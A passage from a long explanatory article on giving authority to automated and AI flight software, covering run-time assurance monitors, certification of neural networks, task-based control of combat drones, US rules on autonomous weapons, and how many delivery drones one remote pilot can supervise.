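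A pilot trying to break the rules gives the filter a demanding test, but may not make the same mistakes as a neural network. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to a neural network's output, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) used small drones to demonstrate the same combination of filter and network on a spacecraft inspection task.

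Until recently, the X-62A did not use real-world sensors, a weakness noted in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (The Aviationist, 2025) describes an upgrade programme meant to add them. In April 2026, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards other aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights.

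A parallel set of tests that month dealt more directly with authority over the aircraft. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that engineers installed an agent from an outside supplier and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. If such rules work with any supplier's agent, engineers won't have to build a new monitor each time somebody retrains a network.

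DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers had added a kit to the jet without changing its core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and uses a switch to change between human and AI control. The next programme will test several agents in flight and work towards combat beyond visual range.

### Taking the safety pilot away

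Unlike an unmanned aircraft, all these fighters had a pilot on board. Hobbs and colleagues limited their analysis to a flight test and acknowledged that an operational system would need more. Many of their requirements end with the safety pilot taking over.

A ground controller is a poor substitute. In the descent example, the aircraft would lose another 100 metres of height during a two-second satellite link delay, even if the ground controller reacted instantly, so the takeover would have to begin 187.5 metres above the floor. If the controller also took five seconds to notice the problem and react, it would have to begin at 437.5 metres. If the link had failed, no command would arrive.

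The last resort therefore has to be on board, and a simple conventional autopilot seems the obvious choice. It could fly the aircraft in place of the safety pilot, but it could not observe or judge the situation as the pilot does. Someone would have to turn the soft constraints into firm limits or accept that nothing enforces them. The autopilot also needs a place to land after a 180-degree turn has taken the aircraft away from a fence, which raises all the problems of a lost-link plan again.

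Losing the pilot's view outside matters because the monitor depends on its sensors. In the Have Leash design, the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same position reports, so one false report could cause errors in all three. If the altimeter in the descent example reads 20 metres too high, a monitor that acts at 87.5 metres will let the aircraft sink 20 metres below the floor. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot to compare the instruments with the view outside.

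Giving the monitor its own sensors would help, but some researchers argue that it should use the main system's sensors because those will surely be better. This objection seems weak for measuring height, since a second altimeter of a different type is a modest addition. It is stronger for detecting other aircraft, because a cheap second sensor may miss the ones that matter.

Even a perfect monitor would only keep the flight safe, because an aircraft can stay above its minimum altitude and inside its geofence while it follows the wrong target or searches the wrong stretch of sea. Designers could add a fuel reserve to the safe set, because a computer can calculate whether the aircraft can still reach an airfield. They could not add the judgement of whether finishing a search is worth landing away from base. Run-time assurance therefore supports giving a network limited authority over how to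 fly a manoeuvre, but not over the choice of task, which remains with the ground controller or something like the Master Executive.

### Certifying a part that nobody trusts

Civil aviation gives each function on an aircraft an assurance level from A to E, according to how serious its failure would be. Level A requires the most rigorous development and the most evidence. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) considers whether arrangements that designers already use for complicated software, and some newer ones, could also make a neural network acceptable.

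| Arrangement | How it works | The difficulty with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | The network has to meet the whole safety requirement | No widely accepted way exists to measure its failure rate |
| Network and monitor | The monitor disconnects bad outputs or marks them as invalid | The aircraft loses the function |
| Network and backup | The network reports its own failure, and the backup takes over | Networks are poor at detecting their own errors |
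| Run-time assurance | An independent monitor detects the problem and switches to a backup | The monitor has to catch every failure |
| Divided inputs | The network handles the situations in which it performs well, and conventional software handles the rest | The network still has to meet the full requirement |

Engineers have proposed the last arrangement for ACAS Xu, with networks replacing most of its large tables. Fenn and colleagues point out that this saves memory and power but does not make the system safer. They add that if the conventional software can do the whole job, people may reasonably ask why the aircraft needs the network.

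Run-time assurance is the most promising of the five, and Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that it works in aviation. Its attraction is that the monitor and backup can meet level A while the network meets a lower level. Under current practice this requires three things:

- The network must still reach at least level C.
- The monitor must detect every failure of the network, in all operating conditions.
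- No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

Separate computers could probably achieve the last of these. Fenn and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can meet the first two.

Detecting every failure is more realistic for some jobs than for others. If the network only steers, the monitor can check the aircraft's path and detect a dive towards the ground without knowing what caused it. But if the network has to recognise a runway in a camera picture, no simple calculation shows that it has picked out a road instead. Many of the programs that detect unfamiliar pictures also use machine learning, so a monitor that relied on one would itself need to be monitored.

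Sharing sensor data can also undermine the division between the monitor and the network, though less obviously. Designers usually clean up the data before the network uses it. If the monitor uses the same cleaned-up data, it depends on software built to the network's lower standard. To avoid this, engineers have to develop the shared software to level A or give the monitor its own supply of data.

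Regulators had not settled these questions when Fenn and colleagues wrote in early 2023. In 2021, ASTM had published a standard practice for using run-time assurance to keep complex functions within safe bounds. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had issued its first guidance on machine learning the same year, but that guidance did not yet cover the most safety-critical functions. Industry committees were drafting a process for developing and approving aviation products that use AI, but nobody knew whether regulators would accept it. No guidance described the evidence an applicant would need to show that an architecture containing a neural network was fit for purpose. Fenn and colleagues thought a network working alone might be acceptable where its failure would have little effect, perhaps because its use was very limited, but probably not where the effects would be even moderately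 serious.

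## Combat aircraft: flying is delegated, weapons release is not

People set the X-62A's mission, and the networks on board chose its manoeuvres. The US Air Force plans a similar division of work for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a new class of uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. A fighter pilot will give these jets tasks instead of steering commands.

The Air Force has ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). The prefix Y, as in YFQ-44A, marks a pre-production aircraft. The two drones should enter service around the end of the decade, and the Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032. Pilots of the F-22, a single-seat fighter, will be the first to command them from the air.

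For part of the flight, then, the person in command is flying another aircraft. The radio path is shorter than one through a satellite, so delay matters less. But a fighter pilot has far less attention to spare than a ground controller, and an enemy will try to jam the link.

### Flight software and mission software

A drone of this kind runs two kinds of program. The flight software moves the control surfaces, holds speed and height, and keeps the aircraft within its airframe's limits. The mission software works out where to search, which route to take and when to turn back, and sends its choices to the flight software as headings, heights and speeds. Dudek and Schulte describe the same division in *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, where an on-board program called an agent receives the task and operates the aircraft's ordinary flight management system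 much as a person would.

Testing is probably the best reason to keep the flight software and mission software separate. Mission software has to change whenever the enemy's tactics change. If it shared code with the flight controls, engineers would have to show after every change that the aircraft still flew safely. When the two are separate, engineers can leave the flight software unchanged and retest only the mission software and its connection to the flight software. Separation also limits the harm from mistakes because, as in run-time assurance, the flight software can reject any command for a turn that would break the wings, whatever its source.

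The separation also lets the Air Force buy the two programs from different companies. Military Times (2026) reported in February that Sidekick, a program from Collins Aerospace, had flown on General Atomics' YFQ-42A. The aircraft carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours. A government reference architecture gives suppliers a common way to connect their programs, so in principle the Air Force could replace Sidekick without replacing the aircraft.

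The two programs still need a good deal of information about each other. Suppose the mission software plans a turn at 480 knots and 4 g, but the flight software allows only 2 g because the aircraft is carrying a heavy load. The radius of the turn grows from about 1.6 to 3.6 kilometres, and the aircraft swings 2 kilometres wide of its planned track, perhaps into range of a missile battery that the plan was supposed to avoid. This can happen even when both programs work correctly. To prevent it, the flight software has to report its current limits as well as enforce them.

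### One task, from order to recall

Dudek and Schulte call this way of commanding a drone "task-based guidance". Each task has four parts. The *action* is a military subgoal, such as reconnaissance of a building. The *target* is a point, a moving point, a line or an area. *Success criteria* determine whether the task has succeeded or failed, and *constraints* limit how the drone may do it, such as a deadline or a camera angle. To assign the task, the pilot can name a drone, or can state when the work must happen and let the system find a drone with the right equipment.

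In the example below, which uses invented numbers, an F-22 pilot wants to know whether any warships are sheltering along a stretch of coast. The drone is 60 nautical miles from the coast and flies 8 miles a minute.

| Stage | What happens | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The pilot marks an area on a tablet, chooses a search for ships, allows 20 minutes and forbids the use of radar | The task as entered |
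| Check | The mission software needs 7.5 minutes to get there, 10 to search and 7.5 to return | A warning that the task takes 25 minutes, and an offer to search half the area in 20 |
| Plan | The pilot accepts the smaller area, and the software lays out a route and a search pattern | The planned sequence of actions |
| Execution | The flight software flies the pattern while the mission software examines camera pictures | The current action and the reason for it |
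| Change | An unexpected missile battery switches on, and the detour round it takes 2 minutes | A forecast that the drone can search only 60 per cent of the area in time |
| Report | The drone sends its results and flies back | Ships found, area covered and fuel used |

When the missile battery appears, the drone has to cut the search short or come back late. The pilot made 20 minutes a constraint, so the software should cut the search short unless the pilot says otherwise. But the pilot may have chosen 20 as a round number and be willing to wait 22. The software can't determine this, but the pilot can answer in a second or two, so this is a good time to prompt the pilot.

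The pilot can recall the drone at any stage. The mission software then immediately drops the task and sets a course for the meeting point, which is about 7.5 minutes away if the drone has reached the coast. If jamming blocks the recall, the drone will still leave in time to meet its 20-minute deadline for returning. The pilot loses this protection if the task has no deadline.

### What the pilot must be shown

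Dudek and Schulte worry that a pilot may no longer have "meaningful control" once authority passes to automation and decisions are made by algorithms nobody can interpret. At a minimum, meaningful control should mean that the pilot knows what the drone is about to do, can tell whether that action fits the purpose of the task, and can change it in time.

They divide the drone's feedback into three kinds. *Transparency* discloses the software's decisions. *Assistance* suggests a solution when something is wrong, such as searching half the area. *Interaction* lets the pilot intervene within a task, for example by choosing which part of the coast to search next.

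Transparency also has levels. The display can show what the drone is doing, why, and its forecast of what will happen next. The forecast probably helps a busy pilot most, because a prediction of 60 per cent coverage warns of a failure while there is still time to prevent it. If the display only shows the drone turning left, the pilot has to work out the consequences.

The software must be able to report the actual reasons for its actions. Dudek and Schulte used behaviour trees, which are branching sets of conditions and actions that a program runs through repeatedly. Each branch can carry a description, such as "avoiding missile battery", so the display can report the condition that caused a turn. A neural network has no such labels, and an explanation added afterwards may not match what the network computed. But a behaviour tree contains only the branches its designers thought of, which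 is a weakness in combat because the enemy tries to do things the designers did not anticipate.

All of this is sensible and should help, but the evidence so far that it does is limited. Dudek and Schulte cite earlier research in which transparency improved operators' performance. They had built voice and touch controls for assigning tasks, but had not yet measured how different kinds of feedback affected pilots.

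### The flights of 2026

An F-22 pilot commanded a drone for the first time in October 2025, over a Nevada test range. The pilot used a tablet to control the drone, a General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The commands went through a new computing module on the fighter. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes the module as an open design meant to make new software easier to add.

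In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew beside both new drones but did not control them. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in early October an F-22 pilot sent "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, and the drone's software carried them out in manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback, who directs an American football team's attack. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) uses the same comparison.

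This is better evidence than the 2025 flight because the drone was a model the Air Force is buying. It shows that one person flying a fighter can give such a drone an order in the air and have its software do the flying. It doesn't show how the pilot would manage several drones, because there was only one. "High-level" is also vague. An order to fly to a point and circle there is high-level compared with moving a stick, but the software needs hardly any judgement to obey it. Searching the coast takes more judgement, particularly once the missile battery appears.

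The combat was simulated, so the flight also did not show how a pilot would authorise a real shot. The YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, in a separate test earlier in the year (曾, 2026, *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*). Firing a missile from a drone and commanding the drone from a fighter are both necessary steps, but combining them under time pressure is harder than doing either alone.

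On 10 September, the US Navy and General Atomics tested mission planning with an MQ-20 in California. The Navy was preparing for its own future Collaborative Combat Aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Tests CCA Operations With MQ-20*. According to the company's own account, carried in Seapower's *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), engineers extended the Navy's existing planning system so that it passed objectives, constraints and threat information to the mission software in a standard form. People set the objectives, priorities and coordination rules, and the software adapted the plan during the exercise, which included both real and simulated participants.

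General Atomics said the flight showed that its software could understand a commander's intent and use judgement. The account supports only the narrower conclusion that the software could read a plan from the Navy's own tools and revise it in real time. This is useful because a drone given the purpose of a search can shorten it more intelligently than one given only a list of waypoints. But to learn whether the revisions were good, the Navy would need to compare them with what experienced crews did in the same situations. Patchett and Sastry proposed a similar comparison for their Master Executive. Simulated opponents also tend to behave as their programmers expect, so a simulated battle may be easier for the software to plan for than a real one.

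### Less work, or different work?

Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22, praised the "simple and intuitive interfaces" used in the October 2025 flight. On 1 December 2026, however, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference that the load was already overwhelming operators, and that the Air Force would "risk drowning people in the data" when it connected everything. Trevithick reports that Cropsey compared a good design to a telephone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. He thought the pilot's decisions about where to point and what to shoot would have to become largely intuitive.

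These two views are compatible, because each command may be simple to enter while the information that comes with it is too much for one person. Delegation frees the pilot from continuously steering a second aircraft, which would hardly be possible anyway. The pilot instead has to describe tasks to the drone, check its plans, notice when a task is going wrong and respond to its prompts.

Pilots editing waypoints in the NASA simulation by Fern and colleagues found that describing what they wanted could take longer than doing it themselves. A good tasking display should be faster than that route editor, but a pilot still has to think about the deadline and the limits before giving the order.

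Supervisory work also comes in bursts. When the missile battery switches on, the F-22 pilot has to make a decision for the drone just as they receive a warning and have to turn their own aircraft away. The pilot's average workload may fall while the busiest ten seconds get harder, and those seconds matter more in combat.

Having the drone ask fewer questions would help, up to a point. For example, the software could apply the deadline without asking and mention it in the report. But Dudek and Schulte caution that involving pilots in some choices may keep them more alert than passive monitoring would. They also expect faster automation to increase the pressure on pilots, because it leaves less time for each decision.

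So delegation changes the kind of work the pilot does, but whether it also reduces the amount depends on how long the pilot can safely ignore the drone. Researchers could test this by having pilots fly the same simulated battle with and without a drone, and measuring how well they fly their own aircraft, how many threats they miss and how quickly they catch the drone's mistakes. Past proposals range from three to eight drones per fighter, and the question matters more with each additional drone.

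### Who approves a weapon

A pilot can correct a bad search by ordering another, but can rarely call back a missile. A missile launch fits Patchett and Sastry's definition of a decision, an irrevocable commitment of resources, better than almost anything else an aircraft does. This is a good reason to delegate flying more freely than weapons release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, however, that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which sorts weapons by what the human operator does. The last two columns of the table relate these categories to the PACT scale and to the loss of a link.

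| Category | What the operator does | Nearest PACT level | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets | 3 | The weapon may finish that attack but may not pick another target |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches the weapon select and attack targets, and can stop it | 4 | Nobody can stop it |
| Autonomous without supervision | Decides to activate it | Beyond the scale, because nobody can interrupt | Nothing changes |

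Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, rank those that the operator has selected, and choose when to fire, but a person must choose the targets. If an F-22 pilot tells a drone to attack a particular flight of four enemy aircraft, the drone could decide when to release each missile and still count as semi-autonomous.

The size of the group matters too. Those four aircraft or a particular formation of tanks would each be a "specific target group", but a type of aircraft or a model of tank would not. An order to attack any enemy fighter in a certain area would therefore leave target selection to the drone, making the drone an autonomous weapon.

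Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering must agree, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials must agree again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. These officials approve the system and its intended use, while commanders and operators still decide on individual attacks under the law of war and the rules of engagement.

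The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside its approval. This requirement could become burdensome for mission software that is meant to change quickly, so designers have another reason to keep the part that selects targets separate from the rest.

A drone that attacks only targets its pilot selects needs no senior review, but one that can also select targets itself generally needs it. The directive exempts some defensive weapons, including supervised ones that protect a crewed aircraft from sudden or massed attack and target equipment rather than people. A drone that shot down missiles heading for the F-22 might qualify. The argument for this exemption is much the same as for automatic collision avoidance.

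The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. Congress now requires the Defense Department to report any waiver. Human Rights Watch also cites a department spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed the review. Seven years after the original directive, there was therefore no known record from which to judge whether the review works well.

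### What "appropriate" judgement requires

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why the military uses the weapon. A person does not have to approve each shot. A commander who assesses an area and decides to send an autonomous weapon there may have exercised enough judgement, even though the weapon then picks its own targets.

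The US government has defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, places and even functions of one weapon. This is reasonable, since a decoy and a missile should not need the same supervision, but a flexible standard is also hard to fail. Human Rights Watch complained that the 2023 revision left key terms ambiguous, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

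Other parts of the directive are more definite. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Operators need training in the weapon's limits. The weapon has to complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator before continuing.

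Limits on time and area are important here because a commander's judgement at launch becomes less reliable as the weapon searches farther and longer. A weapon that may search 1,000 square kilometres for an hour covers 100 times the area for 12 times as long as one that may search 10 square kilometres for 5 minutes. If wrong targets turn up at random, it has 1,200 times as many chances to encounter one. It seems odd to say that both launch decisions involve the same amount of human judgement. An approval that stated the time and area limits in numbers would be much easier to check.

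Congress may tighten the standard. The Senate Armed Services Committee completed a draft defence bill on 10 June 2026 that would write the review process into law and specify in more detail what human judgement involves. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the requirements, including operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, adequate monitoring data, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. The committee also wants a register of failures and near misses, and would give an important part of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

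Most of these requirements depend on a working link.

### After jamming cuts the link

Jamming is the military's strongest reason to give the aircraft more authority. An enemy with a transmitter can cut the link as the drone reaches its target. If the drone must then turn back, the enemy has stopped an expensive aircraft without hitting it, and can do the same to the next one. The Congressional Research Service notes the belief that autonomous weapons could operate where poor or blocked communications would stop other systems. Senior US officials have also argued that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its rivals do.

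Some drones in the war in Ukraine can complete an attack after jamming cuts the link to the operator. Broadly, the operator chooses a target on a video screen, and on-board software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight. The drone has authority to finish the attack, but a person has selected the target. This is close to the directive's semi-autonomous category and resembles the guided missiles that have long homed in on a target after launch without further help.

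Letting a drone that has lost its link look for a target would be a much larger step. The case for the smaller step is fairly strong when the gap is a few seconds, since little is likely to change. Even then, people may walk into view or try to surrender, or the software may lock onto a similar object nearby, and nobody can call off the attack.

For the larger step, the argument from jamming has a gap. It shows that the drone cannot ask a person, but not that the drone is a good enough judge to do without one. The difference shows up in a simple sum. Suppose that hitting the right target is worth 1 point, hitting a wrong one costs 9, and turning back counts as 0. If the drone is right with probability *p*, an attack is worth

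*p* − 9 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 90 per cent. A drone that is right 80 per cent of the time should turn back. Jamming does nothing to lower that threshold. It may well lower *p*, because an enemy who jams the link may also falsify satellite navigation signals and put out decoys. The directive itself lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

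A more important target lowers the accuracy the drone needs to justify an attack. If success is worth 3 points, the drone needs to be right only 75 per cent of the time, so a drone that is right 80 per cent of the time should attack. Military necessity can therefore favour an attack because the target is valuable, but not because the link has been lost. This calculation leaves out the law of war, which does not allow commanders simply to trade civilian lives against military gains.

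Supporters of autonomy can fairly reply that people make terrible mistakes too. A 2018 US government paper argued that automatic identification could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. Ramos (2026) draws on his service as an American Ranger in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement, but he concedes in his title, *We Shot the Wrong People*, how badly that judgement can fail. Autonomous systems should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, who may be tired and frightened. The comparison should also account for the fact that a flaw in a program exists in every drone that carries it, whereas the next soldier may not repeat another's mistake.

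Reliability was also at issue in a dispute early in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defence but said that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model in an autonomous weapon. Amodei's objection concerns general-purpose AI models. A narrow program that recognises one kind of radar might be more reliable, but its makers would still have to show that it is, even when an enemy is trying to fool it.

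Until somebody can show that, a jammed drone could keep its authority to fly home, avoid threats and search, but not to begin an attack. It could finish an attack on a target the pilot had already selected, but only for a short time, because the target may move somewhere more populated. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves about 80 metres in five seconds, but in five minutes it can drive 5 kilometres, from an empty road into the middle of a town.

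## One remote pilot for many drones: workload and the law

A fighter pilot may soon direct a few drones while flying another aircraft. Companies that deliver parcels or inspect power lines would like one person to supervise far more, largely to save on wages. If a supervisor costs $50 an hour (an invented figure), wages add $50 to each drone's hourly cost when one person supervises one drone, $5 when they supervise ten, and 50 cents when they supervise a hundred.

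In such a fleet, each drone needs authority to choose its own route round a storm, even if the control link is working and the supervisor is able to choose one, because the supervisor has 99 other drones to oversee.

### What the supervisor decides

The American rules for small drones, known as Part 107, prohibit one person from operating several at once without a waiver. The FAA funded a group of universities called ASSURE to study what would have to change. Adams, Uriarte and colleagues (2022) describe a delivery service in *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* in which one supervisor oversees up to 100 identical drones. They based the scenario on public information and industry interviews. The 100 figure is an assumption to be studied, and no company had shown it to be safe.

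In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) divide the work of controlling an aircraft into loops, one inside another. The table applies these loops to a delivery drone.

| Loop | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Holding height in a gust | The drone |
| Navigation | Following the route and staying out of forbidden airspace | The drone, within limits the supervisor has set |
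| Mission | Whether to stop taking orders as the weather worsens | The supervisor, with advice from software |
| Health monitoring | Noticing a weak battery | The drone raises the alarm, and the supervisor may step in |

The outer loops depend on the inner ones, since a drone must be able to hold its height to deliver anything. A person flying one drone by hand has little attention left for its route and almost none for the rest of the fleet. Cummings and colleagues therefore conclude that one person can manage several aircraft only if automation handles motion and routine navigation.

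### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can look after. A common formula is

*number of aircraft* = *neglect time* ÷ (*interaction time* + *waiting time*) + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can operate acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it. If a drone can be left alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the supervisor can deal with 120 ÷ 20 = 6 others in the meantime, for a total of seven. If each drone also waits 20 seconds before the supervisor starts to help, the total falls to 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4.

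A short delay thus cuts the fleet by almost half, though this depends on what causes the delay. If the supervisor spends those 20 seconds finding the right drone on the screen and remembering what it was doing, the delay takes up working time and belongs in the formula. If the drone is waiting because the supervisor is busy with another one, the formula counts the same seconds twice, as waiting and as interaction with the other drone. A better display can shorten the first kind of delay much more than the second.

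With seven drones, the supervisor is busy for every second of the cycle and has no time to take a break or consider the weather. Seven is therefore an upper limit and would be a poor basis for staffing.

### When every drone needs help at once

Delivery drones should need attention much less often than every two minutes. If each one has a problem once in 50 flight hours (3,000 minutes), and each problem takes the supervisor two minutes, the formula without waiting time gives a maximum of 3,000 ÷ 2 + 1 = 1,501 drones.

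A supervisor with only 100 of these drones would get two problems an hour and spend four minutes of each hour dealing with them. If the problems occur independently, there is about a 6 per cent chance that a second one will begin while the supervisor is dealing with the first. This would happen about once in an eight-hour shift, and a company could probably manage it by having a colleague nearby.

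But drones in the same city share the same weather, and often the same phone network and software. A thunderstorm or a network failure can cause problems for all of them at once. The next table shows how long the last drone would wait if every drone needed two minutes of individual help.

| Drones per supervisor | Wages per drone-hour | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | None |
| 10 | $5 | 18 minutes |
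| 20 | $2.50 | 38 minutes |
| 100 | $0.50 | 3 hours 18 minutes |

Most small drones would run out of battery well before the end of the longest wait. Going from one drone per pilot to ten saves $45 per drone-hour, but going from ten to a hundred saves only another $4.50 and makes the longest wait 11 times as long. The economic case for ten drones per pilot is therefore much stronger than the case for a hundred, at least on wages alone.

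Five supervisors could share 100 drones instead of taking 20 each. Sharing would help when problems arise independently, because one of them would nearly always be free. In the storm, however, all five would be busy and the last drone would still wait 38 minutes.

A supervisor can also give the whole fleet one order, such as to stop all departures, and this takes no longer for a hundred drones than for ten. But the drones already in the air are in different places with different amounts of battery left, so each needs its own landing site. Each drone must be able to choose that site without help, even if the supervisor may change it.

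### Approving, vetoing and not looking

If each of 100 drones makes six flights an hour and asks for one approval per flight, the supervisor receives 600 requests an hour. At 10 seconds each, answering an hour's requests would take 100 minutes, so the supervisor cannot approve every decision individually at this ratio. The supervisor could veto decisions only in a formal sense, because there would be six seconds for each message and no time for anything else.

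Experiments with smaller groups of aircraft have had more mixed results. Cummings and colleagues reviewed studies in which one person controlled several vehicles. In one set of experiments with up to four aircraft, people performed best, and trusted the system most, when the computer waited for their approval, and more automation made their performance worse. Other research found that requiring approval could work badly under a high workload, and that letting the computer act unless the person vetoed it could improve performance when people were scheduling high-level tasks for several aircraft. These results are compatible if approving actions keeps people well informed until the requests arrive faster than they can read them.

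A veto has its own danger, automation bias, in which people come to rely on the computer and stop checking it. Cummings and colleagues cite the American Patriot missile system, which gave its operators in the Iraq war about 15 seconds to veto an attack. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training, so bias was probably not the only cause.

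Requiring a person to approve each plan does not prevent this bias either. In an experiment on combat drones, operators could accept or reject each plan the computer proposed. The plans were usually correct, and the researchers noticed that operators had begun to accept them automatically. With more automation, operators attacked more objects that were not targets. A supervisor who has approved 300 good delivery routes in a row will probably not study the next one closely.

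### How many aircraft people have managed

The review by Cummings and colleagues also collected estimates of how many vehicles one person could control.

| Vehicles | What the person still did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Small surveillance drones | Navigation and cameras, with reliable automation | 2 |
| Combat drones | Accepted, rejected or replaced plans for targets and routes | 4, after tests with 4, 6 and 8 |
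| Combat drones attacking air defences | Managed the mission under heavy workload | 5 |
| Search munitions | Set high-level goals | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Managed the mission only | 12 |

The numbers rise as the person does less, which supports the idea of fan-out. But the researchers doubted that the studies could be properly compared, because the studies differed in what counted as control and in how much was automated. The estimate of eight also assumed that the munitions could coordinate with each other in ways no operational system yet could. The missile figure is a poor guide to a delivery fleet because missiles, unlike delivery drones, don't have to return and land.

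The ASSURE project updated the evidence to 2022. Adams and colleagues began with about 200 papers and kept about 100. Most described experiments in which people controlled groups of two to 20 simulated vehicles. The delivery scenario has five times as many drones as the largest of those groups.

The experiments had other weaknesses. Participants generally had no drone pilot's certificate or aviation experience, and most of the simulations did not model realistic aircraft control. None of the studies flew real vehicles on missions like those that companies are planning. Researchers often asked participants how busy they felt or how much they trusted the automation, but very few counted collisions, lost drones or airspace violations, which can happen even when the operator feels calm and trusts the automation.

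Adams and colleagues then wrote detailed scenarios. For deliveries, they described a normal flight, 38 unexpected events and 10 distractions. They also described a harder job in which up to 11 drones of different types light a controlled fire along a ridge. Those drones have to coordinate, so a failure in one creates work for the others. The simple fan-out formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that each drone's neglect time is independent of the others'.

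The delivery scenario assumes that the surroundings rarely change, the weather is predictable and communications are reliable. These assumptions are reasonable under ordinary conditions, but they leave out unexpected weather and communication failures, two of the most likely reasons for a whole fleet to need help at once. The list of unexpected events can make up for this only if it includes events that affect many drones together.

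The team had also planned to test people in a simulator, but in September 2021 it dropped that task and expanded its work on computer models of the supervisor. The team could easily run the models on thousands of combinations of workload and events, and it used them to find out which factors were worth testing with real people. The model results are much weaker evidence that a real person could supervise 100 drones, because a modelled supervisor gets distracted only in the ways its designers thought of. Adams and colleagues concluded that the FAA would need answers to further questions before it could write substantial rules. In 2026 British law reformers still described trials as vital for gathering the evidence.

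### What "able to intervene" assumes

The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) sets out how the law of England and Wales might deal with these fleets. The Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, did the review at the request of the government and the Civil Aviation Authority. It published 38 recommendations on 20 May 2026.

British law classes an unmanned flight as autonomous if no remote pilot can intervene. Otherwise the flight is remotely piloted, even if the aircraft flies itself and a person only watches. The Commission recommended keeping this division because it makes clear who is responsible.

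As in ICAO's definition, an aircraft that someone can overrule is not autonomous. Even a drone at PACT level 5 is therefore remotely piloted, and the person who can interrupt it is its pilot.

Like any veto, a rule of this kind works only if the pilot can notice the trouble, decide and get a command to the aircraft in time. A pilot with one drone and a good link usually can, but a pilot with a hundred may be able to do so for any single drone and not for the whole fleet. In the storm, the supervisor could intervene in any one flight but not in all of them before their batteries ran out, yet every drone would still legally count as remotely piloted.

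Some respondents wanted the Commission to create a new legal role, the "flight supervisor", for someone who oversees many aircraft and steps in only by exception. The Commission declined. A person who can override the aircraft already fits the definition of a remote pilot, and the Commission thought it would be difficult to separate the two roles. It also wanted to stay consistent with international aviation law, and thought there was too little experience to define the new role well.

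The Commission recommended that, if the Civil Aviation Authority approves such operations, the rules should state plainly that one remote pilot may be the pilot of several aircraft at once. No British law specifically forbids this outside the "open" category of low-risk flights, but the Commission found that the lack of an explicit rule created uncertainty.

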